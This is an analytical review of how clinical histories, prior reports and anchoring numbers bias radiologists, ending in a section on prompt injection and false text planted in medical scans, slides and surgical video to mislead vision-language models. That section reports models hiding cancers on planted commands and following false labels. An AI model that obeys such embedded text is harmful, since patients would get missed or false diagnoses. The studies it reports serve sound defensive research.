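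Neither experiment shows how the requests that radiologists receive in ordinary work affect their reports. In *The influence of clinical information on the reporting of CT by radiologists*, Leslie, Jones and Goddard (2000) had two of three consultants report on each of 50 consecutive patients' CT scans, first without the clinical information and then with it. Of the 100 reports, 19 changed. The researchers could check 15 of the changes against what later happened to the patient. Ten had made the report more accurate and five less accurate.

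In three of those five cases the clinical information was wrong. The other two reports got worse even though the information was apparently correct, so accurate text does not guarantee a better report. Fifteen cases are too few for a reliable rate, but two reports improving for every one that got worse fits quite well with the reviews, which found that the history helps on average and does harm in a minority of cases.

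How much harm wrong clinical histories do overall depends on how often requests contain them. Lacson and colleagues (2018), whose study is also in Castillo and colleagues' review, compared 315 requests for spine and abdominal scans with the referring clinicians' own notes. They judged that missing or conflicting information could have affected the interpretation in 43 percent of cases. That figure combines omissions with false information, and a radiologist can notice an omission much more easily than a falsehood.

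### Criterion shift

A radiologist who finds more disease after reading the history may have become better at telling diseased images from healthy ones, or may just have become more willing to call an image abnormal. The second change, called a criterion shift, increases both correct detections and false alarms.

Signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty, makes the difference precise. Suppose a reader's impression of each film is a score. Healthy films average 0 and diseased films average 1.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. The reader calls a film abnormal if its score is above a cut-off, called the criterion. The table compares errors per 100 patients under two criteria.

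| | Criterion of 1.5 | Criterion of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 50% | 77% |
| Specificity | 93% | 77% |
| Errors if 25 patients have the disease | 18 | 23 |
| Errors if 50 patients have the disease | 28 | 23 |

Moving the criterion from 1.5 to 0.75 catches another 27 of every 100 diseased patients and wrongly flags another 16 of every 100 healthy ones. The reader is no better at telling diseased films from healthy ones. The two groups are still 1.5 apart on average, and the area under the ROC curve is 0.86 in both columns because the films' order from least to most suspicious has not changed.

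If the history instead helped the reader better distinguish diseased films from normal ones, raising the average for diseased films from 1.5 to 2, the stricter criterion would catch 69 percent of the diseased patients and specificity would stay at 93 percent. A rise in sensitivity alone, such as Doubilet and Herman's, therefore cannot show that readers saw more in the films.

A criterion shift isn't necessarily a mistake. In the bottom two rows of the table, the stricter criterion causes fewer errors when a quarter of the patients have the disease, and the more lenient one causes fewer when half do. If a radiologist can tell from the history which of these groups a patient belongs to, the radiologist should use that information.

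The same point follows from Bayes' rule. Take a finding that is three times as likely in patients with a disease as in patients without it, such as a faint opacity on an X-ray. To update on the finding, a reader multiplies the odds of disease by three:

- If the history suggests a 10 percent chance of disease, the odds are 1 to 9. The finding raises them to 3 to 9, or 25 percent.
- If the history suggests a 50 percent chance, the odds are 1 to 1. The finding raises them to 3 to 1, or 75 percent.

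The disease is therefore still unlikely in the first patient and likely in the second, although the two X-rays look the same. A reader who treats false alarms and misses as equally bad should report the disease only in the second patient. Someone who only compared the two reports might conclude that the history had biased the reader.

This reasoning depends on the history giving the right odds. If the second patient's history is wrong and the true chance is 10 percent, the reader has reported a disease that the patient probably does not have. The reasoning also applies only when the question is whether the patient has the disease, not just what the film shows.

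### Mammograms read twice

In 1997 Joann Elmore and colleagues published an experiment on mammography in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Ten radiologists read mammograms from the same 100 women twice, five months apart. Eighteen of the women had breast cancer. The radiologists saw the clinical history at the first reading for a random half of the women and at the second reading for the rest, so practice could not favour either condition. According to a press statement from the University of Washington, where Elmore worked, the radiologists did not know that they were seeing the same mammograms twice or what the study was measuring.

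A history counted as "alerting" if the woman had reported an abnormality, such as a lump or nipple discharge, or had a family history of breast cancer. Radiologists' interpretations shifted slightly but consistently toward what the history suggested. Overall diagnostic accuracy did not change, but radiologists recommended more tests for women without cancer when the history was alerting, and fewer tests for women with cancer when it was not.

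This looks like a criterion shift without any gain in discrimination. If so, it should also have helped some patients, with alerting histories leading to more tests for women with cancer and non-alerting ones sparing some healthy women unnecessary tests. These benefits could explain how the history caused both kinds of harm without lowering overall accuracy.

The press statement quotes Elmore as saying that radiologists are "much less accurate" when they know the history, but the paper reports that accuracy was unaltered. The quotation goes on to describe the missed cancers and unneeded tests, which are real findings, but leaves out the benefits that a shift would also bring. The statement's opening sentence, which calls the effect "small but significant", is closer to the paper.

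Elmore and colleagues also showed five of the cases a third time with a deliberately misleading history. On average, four of the ten radiologists changed their diagnosis toward the false history, but only one changed a biopsy recommendation. The radiologists may have been more reluctant to change their minds about an invasive procedure. Five cases are very few, though, and radiologists sometimes change their diagnosis on a second reading even when nothing else has changed. Other experiments have tested wrong histories more thoroughly.

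The sample makes the results hard to apply to routine screening. Eighteen percent of the women had cancer and 64 percent had some abnormality on the mammogram, both much higher rates than among women who come for a regular check. Nearly everyone in a screening clinic is healthy, so extra tests after alerting histories would affect far more women than missed cancers after reassuring ones.

### When the history helps a radiologist see

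Criterion shift can't explain all the results of these experiments. In the study of foot X-rays, the drawing that marked the site of pain raised sensitivity from 67 to 73 percent, while specificity went from 93 to 94 percent. The change in specificity wasn't statistically significant, but a criterion shift alone should have lowered it. Loy and Irwig also found instances in which clinical information raised sensitivity without lowering specificity.

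Text can help a reader find an injury by giving its location. A foot has 26 bones, and a subtle fracture may be visible in only one small part of one of them. A reader who knows where it hurts can spend longer on that part. In the study of injured limbs, readers in both conditions knew which limb was hurt ("injured hand", for example), but telling them the exact site raised the number of correct answers from 253 to 281 out of 350. All seven readers missed fewer injuries when they knew the site.

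Berbaum and colleagues (1994) tested whether the history has to come before the reader looks at the image. As Castillo and colleagues describe the experiment, nine readers interpreted 64 chest and abdominal X-rays of children three times, at intervals of four months. They knew only the child's age and sex on one occasion, received the history before viewing the X-ray on another, and received it after viewing on the third. The areas under the ROC curve were:

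| History | Area |
|---|---|
| None | 0.675 |
| After viewing | 0.693 |
| Before viewing | 0.745 |

The history significantly improved accuracy when it came first, but accuracy with the history given afterwards was not significantly different from accuracy without it.

The effect of order suggests that the history changed how readers searched the X-ray or interpreted it. A history of cough and fever is equally strong evidence of pneumonia whether the reader learns of it before or after looking, so the order should have mattered little if readers had only added the history to their impression of the X-ray. Alternatively, the late history may have failed to help because readers had already formed an opinion and were reluctant to revise it. The areas alone don't show which explanation is right.

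In another experiment by Berbaum's group, from 1988, an early tentative diagnosis helped radiologists detect complex lesions on chest X-rays but not simple nodules. Radiologists probably look for nodules on every chest X-ray, so a hint to look for them would add little.

The text can also change a report without changing what the radiologist sees. Aubin and colleagues (2010) had six radiologists report on 79 MRI scans of the neck. All of the reports described the course of the vertebral arteries when the request asked about it, and none did when it didn't. In Cohen and Ellett's (2012) study of X-rays of children with feeding tubes, the report gave the position of the tube's tip in 134 of 141 cases when the request asked for it, but in only 4 of 13 when it did not. The radiologists probably noticed most of these tubes and left out the position because nobody had asked. Some of the "missed"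 findings in other experiments may also be omissions, although readers who rate every film for a named abnormality have less opportunity to leave things out.

### Which should come first

Elmore and colleagues recommended that radiologists look at the mammogram and form a preliminary conclusion before they read the history. They thought this might prevent some unnecessary tests and some false reassurance. They still wanted the history to be available, especially for women with a lump or other symptoms, because it helps the radiologist choose additional views. Researchers have raised the same question about when to show radiologists an AI system's opinion.

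Berbaum and colleagues' 1994 result counts against this advice, because the history helped readers little once they had viewed the X-ray. Castillo and colleagues take it as a reason to improve the requests that radiologists see at the start. But the two experiments measured different things. Elmore and colleagues compared readings with and without the history and did not test the order they recommended. Berbaum and colleagues measured detection in children's X-rays, not whether readers who looked first made better decisions about further tests.

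A sensible compromise would be for a radiologist to write down an impression of the image before reading the history, then search the image again. This would keep a record of what the image showed on its own and still let the history guide the second search. It would take longer, and it would work only if the second search were as thorough as one that began with the history. In the study of 247 chest X-rays, reading with the history added an average of only 6.5 seconds.

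### Counting the history twice

The radiologist's report usually goes back to the referrer, who wrote the clinical history and has already taken it into account. If the radiologist also used the history to reach a conclusion, the referrer may count it twice without realising.

Suppose 10 percent of patients at a clinic have a disease, and one patient's history is nine times as likely in people with the disease as in people without it. The history raises the odds of disease from 1:9 to 1:1, or a 50 percent chance. The radiologist then sees the finding from the earlier example, which triples the odds to 3:1, and correctly reports that the disease is probable, with a 75 percent chance.

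The referrer, who has also reached 50 percent from the history, assumes that the radiologist went by the X-ray alone. To take an average patient from 10 percent to 75 percent, an X-ray would have to multiply the odds by 27. The referrer therefore multiplies even odds by 27 and arrives at 96 percent. The radiologist and the referrer have each updated correctly on what they believed, but together they have counted the history's factor of nine twice:

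(1/9) × 9 × 9 × 3 = 27, or 96 percent

Counting the history twice is the same as giving the text a weight of 2 in Barua and colleagues' formula. It makes the referrer far too confident, and the error grows as the history becomes more persuasive. A false history would do the most damage, because the report would seem to confirm it independently. The referrer can avoid the error by accepting the radiologist's 75 percent as the final answer, but has to know that this figure already includes the history.

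Double counting also affects how to interpret the experiments. *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* (2006) uses the example of women with breast symptoms who had a mammogram and then an ultrasound scan. Ultrasound readings made with the mammogram had an area under the ROC curve 4.6 percent higher than readings made without it. But some of that gain came from the mammogram, which the woman's doctor could consult anyway. The fair comparison adds the mammogram to both kinds of ultrasound reading, and the differences were then much smaller.

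The paper points out that the obvious comparison, between readings made with and without the clinical history, can show an improvement even when the history has made the final decision worse. Knowing the history may lead readers to over- or underinterpret the image, and they may combine the two sources badly. A doctor who received a reading made without the history could have combined them better.

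This weakens the reviews' main conclusion considerably. When the area under the curve rises from 0.75 to 0.84 with the patient's chart, part of the increase may only reflect how much information the chart contains about the disease. A reader who shifted the criterion for each film according to its history would score better without seeing anything more in the films, as long as the histories were mostly right. The experiments show that reports are usually more accurate with the history, but not how much the referrer's final decision improves. Location cues are less open to this objection, because knowing where the foot hurts doesn't tell the referrer whether a bone is broken.

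Norman, Brooks and colleagues gave expert and novice radiologists difficult chest X-rays of children who were either healthy or had bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways. Each X-ray came with an invented history that supported one diagnosis or the other. The history affected the readers' diagnoses and their ratings of which features were present in the film. This suggests that a referrer would not fully avoid double counting the history by ignoring the radiologist's conclusion and relying on the features described in the report.

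Babcook and colleagues found that radiologists reported significantly more signs of bronchiolitis on ambiguous X-rays of healthy children when the history said that the child had the disease. The history made no significant difference to the number of signs they reported on ambiguous X-rays of children who did have it.

Barua and colleagues' rule assumes that text and image supply independent evidence, and it predicted their models' answers well. The radiologists' descriptions of difficult films, however, were not independent of the history. If a report says that the lungs are overinflated and that the child has bronchiolitis, the history may have contributed to both statements, even though the first looks like a reason for the second. Copying the referrer's text into the report, as the Royal College of Radiologists advises, would show which history the radiologist had read. But only a reading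 made before seeing the history can record what the radiologist would have described without it.

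## Radiologists given a wrong history or an arbitrary estimate

Most of the histories in those experiments were true, and Elmore and colleagues tested misleading ones on only five mammograms. *Seeing isn't necessarily believing* (Fawver, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) focuses on wrong histories. Twenty-one radiologists interpreted 16 musculoskeletal cases while wearing eye trackers, and in some cases the history pointed to the wrong diagnosis. Accuracy was about 40 percent lower in those cases, and experience did not protect the radiologists.

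"40 percent lower" could mean a relative drop or a drop in percentage points. If radiologists were right in 80 percent of the other cases, a relative drop would leave them right in 48 percent of the miscued ones, and a percentage-point drop would leave them right in 40 percent. Either drop is large, but the set had only 16 cases. Even if half were miscued, the result would come from only eight cases, and it might not hold for other injuries or other parts of the body.

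Suppose a clinic's radiologists are right in 80 percent of cases with a true history and 48 percent of cases with a false one. If half of the histories are false, overall accuracy is 64 percent. If 2 percent are false, it is 79.4 percent, and hardly anyone would notice the drop from 80 percent, although each case with a false history would be just as likely to be misread. Radiologists might also trust histories more in a clinic where nearly all of them are true, and each false one could then do more harm than in an experiment.

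### Looking at the abnormality and missing it

An eye tracker records where a person looks and for how long. To classify an error, researchers mark the part of the image that contains the abnormality and add up the time the radiologist spent looking at it. If the radiologist never looked there, the error is classed as a failure to look. If they looked only for a moment, they may not have taken the abnormality in. If they looked long enough to take it in but still made the wrong diagnosis, the error is one of judgement. For example, a radiologist makes a judgement error if they look at a fractured wrist bone for two seconds and then report arthritis, as the history suggested.

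Most of the errors that Fawver and colleagues recorded were judgement errors, in which the radiologist looked at the abnormality but drew the wrong conclusion. The misleading histories therefore can't have worked mainly by drawing the radiologists' eyes away from it. Marking where to look on the image may do little to prevent such errors, though it should help a radiologist who never looked at the abnormality. The histories may not have caused all of the judgement errors, because radiologists also misjudge things they have looked at when the history is correct. The best evidence that the histories contributed would be a larger share of judgement errors in the miscued cases than in the others.

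Gaze is also an imperfect guide to what someone has perceived. *Visual Illusions in Radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched for lung nodules in a scan containing an inserted picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of a small nodule. Twenty of them missed the gorilla, most after looking straight at it. An eye-tracking study might class a miss after a direct look as a judgement error, even though these radiologists failed to notice the gorilla rather than misinterpreting it. *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* (2025) counts looking at a diseased area without recognising the disease as a perceptual error. It is therefore safest to treat "judgement error" as a description of where the radiologist looked, which leaves open whether the history changed what they saw or only what they concluded.

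### Signs of disease in healthy children

The bronchiolitis experiment bears on that question because its radiologists reported individual signs as well as a diagnosis. Norman and colleagues described it in 1992, and *Effect of Clinical History on the Interpretation of Chest Radiographs*, published in 1993, almost certainly reports the same experiment. The two papers share three authors, and both describe a set of films with the same four categories and the same two kinds of history, so they should not count as two findings. Castillo and colleagues gave the 1993 paper 3 points out of 9 for quality, the lowest score their review accepted.

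Four expert children's radiologists each read 50 chest X-rays. Each film came with a history of either "fever, cough, and tachypnea" (rapid breathing), which suggests bronchiolitis, or "preoperative screen in a well child". Twenty-six films were ambiguous, and each went to two radiologists with one history and to the other two with the other history. The remaining 24 were clear-cut and always had a true history, because the researchers expected the radiologists to become suspicious if an obviously diseased chest belonged to a "well child". The first seven films were all clear-cut for the same reason.

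On ambiguous films of healthy children, the radiologists reported 14 percent of the possible signs with the well-child history and 28 percent with the suggestive history. They differed mainly because the radiologists reported fewer signs when they believed the child was well. Three experts had read the same films earlier without any history, and compared with their readings, the suggestive history did not increase the number of false signs. The 1993 paper concludes that "features apparently are seen even on normal radiographs", which makes it sound instead as if the suggestive history added signs.

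This comparison is only suggestive, since the earlier readings came from a separate experiment with partly different radiologists. Norman and colleagues also note that half the films showed bronchiolitis and the form listed only signs of bronchiolitis, so the radiologists probably suspected it in every child unless the history said otherwise. In a clinic with a normal mix of patients, a history suggesting bronchiolitis might raise suspicion more.

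The films gave the radiologists very little evidence to check the history against. The experts' ratings of the ambiguous films did not distinguish sick children from healthy ones. In the earlier experiment, where each radiologist read every film twice, a week apart, half of the second readings changed the verdict on at least three of the five signs. The changes tended to go in the same direction, with radiologists adding or dropping several signs together. Even without a history, the radiologists seem to have formed an overall impression of the child and judged the doubtful signs to fit it. The experiment with histories never paired a false history with a clear film, so it can't show how that would affect the reading.

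Four first-year residents, with about eight months of training in radiology, read the films under the same conditions. The history changed their diagnoses at least as much as it changed the experts'. But a comparison with four people in each group could miss a substantial protective effect of experience. Fawver and colleagues' experiment, with 21 radiologists, is a better test but is still too small to rule out a modest benefit.

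Norman and colleagues see nothing improper in letting the history influence either the signs a radiologist reports or the diagnosis, provided that histories are normally valid. A heart can look enlarged on an X-ray because the patient was slightly turned, so a radiologist has to use other information to decide whether an apparent sign is real. This argument is a good defence of what the radiologists did, but it does not solve the referrer's problem of double counting.

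### Knowing that a tumour turned up later

Earlier reports can mislead in the same way as histories. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (2026) attributes some missed cancers to anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to an initial diagnosis or estimate. It shows the mammogram of a 43-year-old woman with scattered calcium deposits, which a radiologist interpreted as benign in 2015. Five years later a different radiologist noticed that the deposits had slowly increased and looked suspicious, and surgery found an early cancer 4.5 centimetres across. Hindsight complicates such examples, because anyone who examines the old mammogram now knows about the later cancer, and that knowledge can change what they see, as a written history can.

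*Outcomes Knowledge May Bias Radiological Decision-making* (Littlefair, Brennan and Mello-Thoms, 2016) reports a test of whether knowing a patient's outcome affects how radiologists read X-rays. The researchers had expert witnesses in mind, because a radiologist who testifies in a malpractice case usually knows the patient's eventual diagnosis. Twelve radiologists searched 40 chest X-rays for lung nodules, which were present in 20. The history given for every patient was a cough lasting at least three weeks. Two weeks later the radiologists read the same X-rays again without knowing they had seen them before. This time the researchers told them that another radiologist had reported the X-rays as normal but that every patient had a lung tumour six months later, and named the lobe where it appeared.

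This history was false for the 20 X-rays without a nodule. On the second reading, the radiologists correctly located 45 percent of the real nodules, up from 35 percent. Nearly all of the improvement was on the less obvious nodules. Wrong marks outside the named lobe fell from 219 to 68, and wrong marks inside it rose from 115 to 153. On the normal X-rays, the average radiologist put 7.8 wrong marks in the named lobe, up from 4.2.

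Yet the radiologists did not call more patients abnormal, as they would have after a simple criterion shift. On the second reading they correctly classified 67 percent of the abnormal X-rays and 51 percent of the normal ones, almost the same as on the first. They had apparently accepted the statement about the lobe and searched there harder, without assuming that a tumour had to be visible. That was sensible, because a tumour that appears on one X-ray may have been too small to see six months earlier.

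All twelve radiologists received the cough history first, so practice may have contributed to the second set of results, but practice is unlikely to explain why wrong marks became rarer in one part of the lungs and more common in another. The results imply that an expert witness who knows where the tumour was will find a faint nodule more easily than the radiologist on trial could have, and may also find one that isn't there.

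A vaguer hint had less effect. Littlefair and Mello-Thoms (2016), in *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall*, had 33 radiologists search 47 chest X-rays, ten of which had a nodule. Each radiologist read the set under two of three conditions, with the patients described as having had cancer, as visa applicants, or not at all. Specificity was lower for "previous cancer" than for "visa applicant" (p = 0.02), and no other difference was significant. With three measures and three pairs of conditions, there were nine comparisons. If the descriptions had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 17 percent chance of at least one p-value of 0.02 or lower.

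An earlier experiment found no loss of accuracy. Reed, Ryan and colleagues (2011), in *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, gave 22 radiologists the same 30 chest X-rays with different expectations of how many would be abnormal. Nafziger (2011) reports in *Expectations don't flummox X-ray interpretation* that those who expected more cancers looked at each image for longer but were no more or less accurate. Accuracy may not have changed because a statement about a whole batch of X-rays gives little information about any one patient.

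### A random number from another radiologist

In its original sense, anchoring does not need relevant information. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* explains that even a random number can shift people's estimates, because they start from it and don't adjust far enough. Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022), in *Biasing Influence of ‘Mental Shortcuts’ on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, tried this with mammograms and 27 radiologists, in two experiments. Each trial had four steps:

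1. A screen showed a number from 0 to 100 for two seconds. The researchers said it was another radiologist's estimate of the percent chance that the next mammogram contained cancer, but a computer had picked it at random.
2. The radiologist gave an initial estimate of that chance.
3. The mammogram appeared, for between 0.2 and 60 seconds in the first experiment. Half of the mammograms showed cancer.
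4. The radiologist gave a final estimate.

The most prominent result is a correlation of 0.68 between the random number and the radiologists' initial estimates in the first experiment. The radiologists made these estimates before seeing the mammogram, when the number was the only information they had, so the correlation shows only that they believed the researchers.

In the first experiment, with 12 radiologists, the final estimates had an area under the ROC curve of 0.46, which is no better than chance. In the second, with 15 others, the area was 0.48 with the number and 0.71 without it, so the same radiologists could tell the mammograms apart to some extent without the number but apparently not with it. Branch and colleagues call the performance without the number highly accurate, which is generous for an area of 0.71.

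A regression on the second experiment gave less clear results. When the radiologists had the number, a rise of 10 points in the initial estimate went with a rise of 4.8 points in the final one, and the presence of cancer added only half a point. Without the number, cancer added about 9 points. The margins of error are wide enough that the two effects of cancer may not really differ.

The higher a radiologist's initial estimate was, the further down the radiologist tended to revise it. Branch and colleagues also treat this as a sign of anchoring, but radiologists who ignored their initial estimates completely would show the same pattern even more strongly, because a higher starting point leaves more room to come down and less to go up. The 4.8 points are better evidence, since they should be close to zero without any anchoring.

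### Was it reasonable to follow the number?

The radiologists thought the number came from a colleague, so following it was partly reasonable. How far it was reasonable can be estimated with the signal detection model from the previous section. Suppose that the number is 90 and that the radiologist takes it as a reliable estimate, so the odds of cancer are 9 to 1. For someone whose unaided area under the curve is 0.71, a typical healthy mammogram multiplies the odds of cancer by only about 0.74:

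9 × 0.74 ≈ 6.7, or 87 percent.

The final estimate should therefore stay close to the number even though the breast is healthy. If a radiologist updated in this way on every trial and the numbers were random, the area under the curve would fall from 0.71 to about 0.59. Branch and colleagues observed a fall to 0.48, which is about twice as large. The extra fall suggests that the radiologists gave the mammogram too little weight, even for people who trusted the number, but with about 90 readings, the difference between 0.48 and 0.59 could be due to chance. The first experiment also suggests that they gave it too little weight, but half of its mammograms were shown for a second or less.

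The calculation assumes complete trust in a stranger's estimate, and a more cautious radiologist would have followed it less. Branch and colleagues accept that the radiologists would probably have largely ignored the numbers if novices had supplied them. They also note that 12 trials may have been too few for anyone to realise that the numbers were useless. They present the experiment as proof that an earlier estimate can override a mammogram under some conditions, and expect a smaller effect under most other conditions.

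The experiment provides little evidence on whether experience protects radiologists from the number's influence. The regression tested whether more experienced radiologists gave higher or lower estimates overall, and found no significant difference, but it did not test whether the number moved their estimates less.

### Second readers in real screening

Wrong answers in these experiments harmed no patients. English breast screening provides a check under real conditions. Two people read each woman's mammograms, and at some centres the second can see the first reader's decision. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) analysed the records of 1,119,191 women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests after her first screening, the second reader agreed in 74.7 percent of cases if the decision was visible and 69.8 percent if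 it was hidden. When the first reader saw no reason to recall her, the second reader recalled her in about 2.3 percent of cases either way.

The five-point effect, which appeared in only one direction, is far smaller than a fall to chance. The two results are only loosely comparable, because the first reader's decisions, unlike Branch and colleagues' numbers, were real evidence about the mammogram. Agreeing with a competent colleague is also not a mistake in itself. But the second reading is meant to provide an independent opinion, and a second reader who goes along with a doubtful recall prevents the review by a third reader or a group that normally follows a disagreement.

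Centres where the second reader could not see the first reader's decision recalled slightly fewer women unnecessarily. Of the women recalled, 22.1 percent had cancer when the decision was hidden and 20.6 percent when it was visible, while screening found cancer in about the same share of all women. Other differences between the centres may explain part of this gap, because first readers also recalled fewer women where their decisions were hidden. Hiding the decisions can't have influenced the first readers, since they always read before the second reader.

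Who made the first decision seems to matter too. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) covers 83,265 screenings in north-east Scotland. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did. They could choose whether to see the first reader's opinion, and the records do not show when they did. Inexperienced readers may have deferred to their seniors, which could be sensible for someone new to the job. De Vries and colleagues found no link between how often a pair of readers agreed and how many cancers they detected, but the 712 cancers were spread over 81 pairs, an average of about nine per pair, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

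## False text written into a medical scan

Branch and colleagues showed radiologists a false estimate on a separate screen before the mammogram appeared. False text can also be written into the scan itself, where a VLM processes it along with the anatomy and a person may not notice it.

Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026), in *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, measured how much damage false text in a scan can do. (OCR, or optical character recognition, is reading words from an image.) They asked ten VLMs with no clinical validation whether each of 600 brain MRI studies showed a tumour. In some conditions the image contained a false radiology report that anyone could see, and in others it contained text that human reviewers could not see. The researchers also tested "immune prompting", a multi-stage defence in the prompt. The analysis covers 27,000 of the 30,000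 answers that a full set across five conditions would contain.

On unaltered scans, the models' median accuracy was 69 percent. With the visible report, all ten models called every healthy brain diseased. The invisible text did less harm, but still cut median accuracy to 43 percent and raised the median share of healthy scans called diseased from 41 to 84 percent. Immune prompting restored only half of the lost accuracy, bringing it to 56 percent, and three models still called every healthy scan diseased.

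The models were poor at this task even without interference. Their median sensitivity was 79 percent and their median specificity 59 percent, so a typical model already raised a false alarm on 41 of every 100 healthy brains, and the invisible text added about 43 more. A reader this weak also has good reason to follow a report. Suppose that half of the scans show a tumour and that the model's own reading is "no tumour". It gives that reading for 21 percent of scans with a tumour and 59 percent of scans without one, so the odds of a tumour are

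0.21 / 0.59 ≈ 0.36,

or a 26 percent chance. Any report that is right more than about 74 percent of the time should outweigh such a reading, and a radiologist's report on a brain tumour presumably is.

Poor scan reading can't be the whole explanation, though, because the ten models differed in how well they read the unaltered scans, and the better ones had zero specificity too. The models' only evidence that a radiologist had written the report was that it appeared in the picture.

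### Models had to learn to read first

In 2021, misleading labels fooled the image model CLIP, which had a simpler form of this weakness. Many medical models avoided the problem for a while because they couldn't read text in images. *MediConfusion* (2024), a test of medical VLMs, includes an image with the correct answer written on it. The commercial models and two open general-purpose ones consistently used the hint, but none of the medical models did, probably because nobody had trained them to read. This is only one image, but it suggests that the useful ability to read text in images also makes models vulnerable to false text.

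In *Coupled or Independent?*, Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026) added false diagnoses as text to photographs of skin lesions and tested three CLIP-type models, two of them medical. In all three, the text moved the model's representation of the photograph towards the meaning of the false diagnosis. The shift was slightly larger in the medical models, so their medical training did not protect them. In one model, the researchers also tested text of the same length in the same place but without a diagnosis, and found no such shift. That model was evidently responding to what the words meant rather than to their covering part of the picture.

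### Commands and false evidence

Text written into a scan can be false evidence, such as "Tumour present", or an instruction, such as "Do not report the tumour". A model may follow the instruction even if it has detected the tumour.

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested whether models would miss cancers when given a planted instruction to describe the organ as healthy. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including CT scans, endoscopy pictures and photographs of melanomas. They put the instruction in the typed prompt, in the image, or in an earlier image in the same conversation. The table gives the share of cancers each model missed.

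| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The experiment included only 18 patients, and it could not measure false alarms because every image contained a cancer. The scoring was also lenient when a model replied that it had ignored the pathology "as instructed". The researchers counted such replies as harmless, presumably because a doctor who read one would learn about the instruction.

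False text can get onto a medical image without an attacker, because pathologists often write on glass slides with a pen. *A pen mark is all you need*, by Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues, examined in late 2024 how such writing affects vision-language models. At five German institutions, an average of 18 percent of slides had pen marks, and about two-thirds of the marked slides contained readable text. The researchers added correct or wrong labels to 42 slides and asked three models for the stage of the tumour, the number of lymph nodes with cancer or the tumour's mutation. Without a label, average accuracy was between 31 and 64 percent, depending on the task. With a wrong label it was 0 percent for all three models, and with a correct one it was 84 to 100 percent.

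They also put the logo of an invented prostate or ovarian cancer centre on slides and asked which organ the tissue came from. With the wrong centre's logo, the models were right in 0 to 9 percent of cases, compared with 18 to 43 percent without a logo. A logo isn't a statement about the patient, but following it isn't absurd, because most slides from a prostate cancer centre probably show prostate tissue and these models could tell little from the tissue itself.

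In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), researchers added false readouts to surgical videos and made them look like the output of a detection system. A false readout of no bleeding lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on clips with visible bleeding from 100 to 77 percent and Qwen 2.5-VL's from 100 to 42 percent. A false readout of bleeding lowered their accuracy on clips without bleeding from 90 to 67 percent and from 70 to 3 percent, respectively. Each figure comes from only ten clips, each shown three times.

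The researchers also had the models describe the colour, flow, source and quantity of blood before giving a verdict, and the readout changed these descriptions too. GPT-o4-mini-high described the flow correctly in 73 percent of cases without the readout and 37 percent with it. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues conclude that the text disrupts perception, not just the final answer. They may be right, but a model could also take its conclusion from the readout and then write descriptions to fit, and the written answers would look the same in both cases.

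A model can reject an instruction planted in a scan without any knowledge of tumours. Legitimate instructions come from the user or the developer, so a command inside a scan is out of place whatever its content. False evidence can't be rejected on the same basis, because a false label looks like a true one and a model is supposed to use reports and side markers. To reject a false "tumour present" label, the model needs either a good reading of the image or some information about who wrote the label. Training a model to ignore commands from untrusted sources provides neither.

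The two studies on cancer images fit this distinction. When the attack was an instruction, a reminder to follow the highest ethical standards cut its success against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8 to 27.8 percent, but did not help the other three models. When the attack was a wrong label or logo, telling the three models tested in that study to look only at the tissue did almost nothing, and none scored above 7 percent. The researchers suggest that an order to hide an obvious tumour arouses suspicion, while labels on slides are normal. The comparison isn't clean, because the two studies used different reminders, images and versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

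### Commands in page images

Text in an image sometimes influences a model much less than the same text typed. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues gave six models documents containing planted commands, either as ordinary text or as page images. In one comparison, Qwen3-VL-8B carried out the commands in 70.96 percent of cases with ordinary text and 1.11 percent with page images. If that held generally, false text in a scan would be only a minor concern.

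The result doesn't hold generally. The comparison covers only one model and two fairly mild commands, one to add a marker to the answer and one to put the answer in a certain format. The main experiment also included a command to replace the answer with a fixed phrase. The table gives the share of commands that four of the models carried out, first from text and then from page images.

| Model | Add a marker | Change the format | Replace the answer |
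|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74% → 5% | 72% → 11% | 99% → 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94% → 47% | 98% → 60% | 31% → 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78% → 0% | 72% → 0% | 30% → 1% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2% → 0% | 5% → 0% | 1% → 0% |

Qwen3-VL-8B most often obeyed the command in page images that changes the answer itself, which is also the command most like a false diagnosis. Trying several versions of a command also helps an attacker. When Liu and colleagues allowed up to eight versions of each command, most of the difference between text and images disappeared for Qwen3-VL-8B and, on the two milder commands, for Gemini. GPT-5-nano remained much safer with images than with text.

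Trouble reading the pages does not fully explain why the models ignored commands in them. In a smaller test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could transcribe and identify more than 90 percent of the two milder commands in page images, but it carried out only 38 percent of one kind and 58 percent of the other. When the user gave permission, it carried out all of them from the same pages. When the researchers replaced Qwen3-VL-8B's page images with a machine transcript, the model obeyed in 41.80 percent of cases, even though the transcript contained errors.

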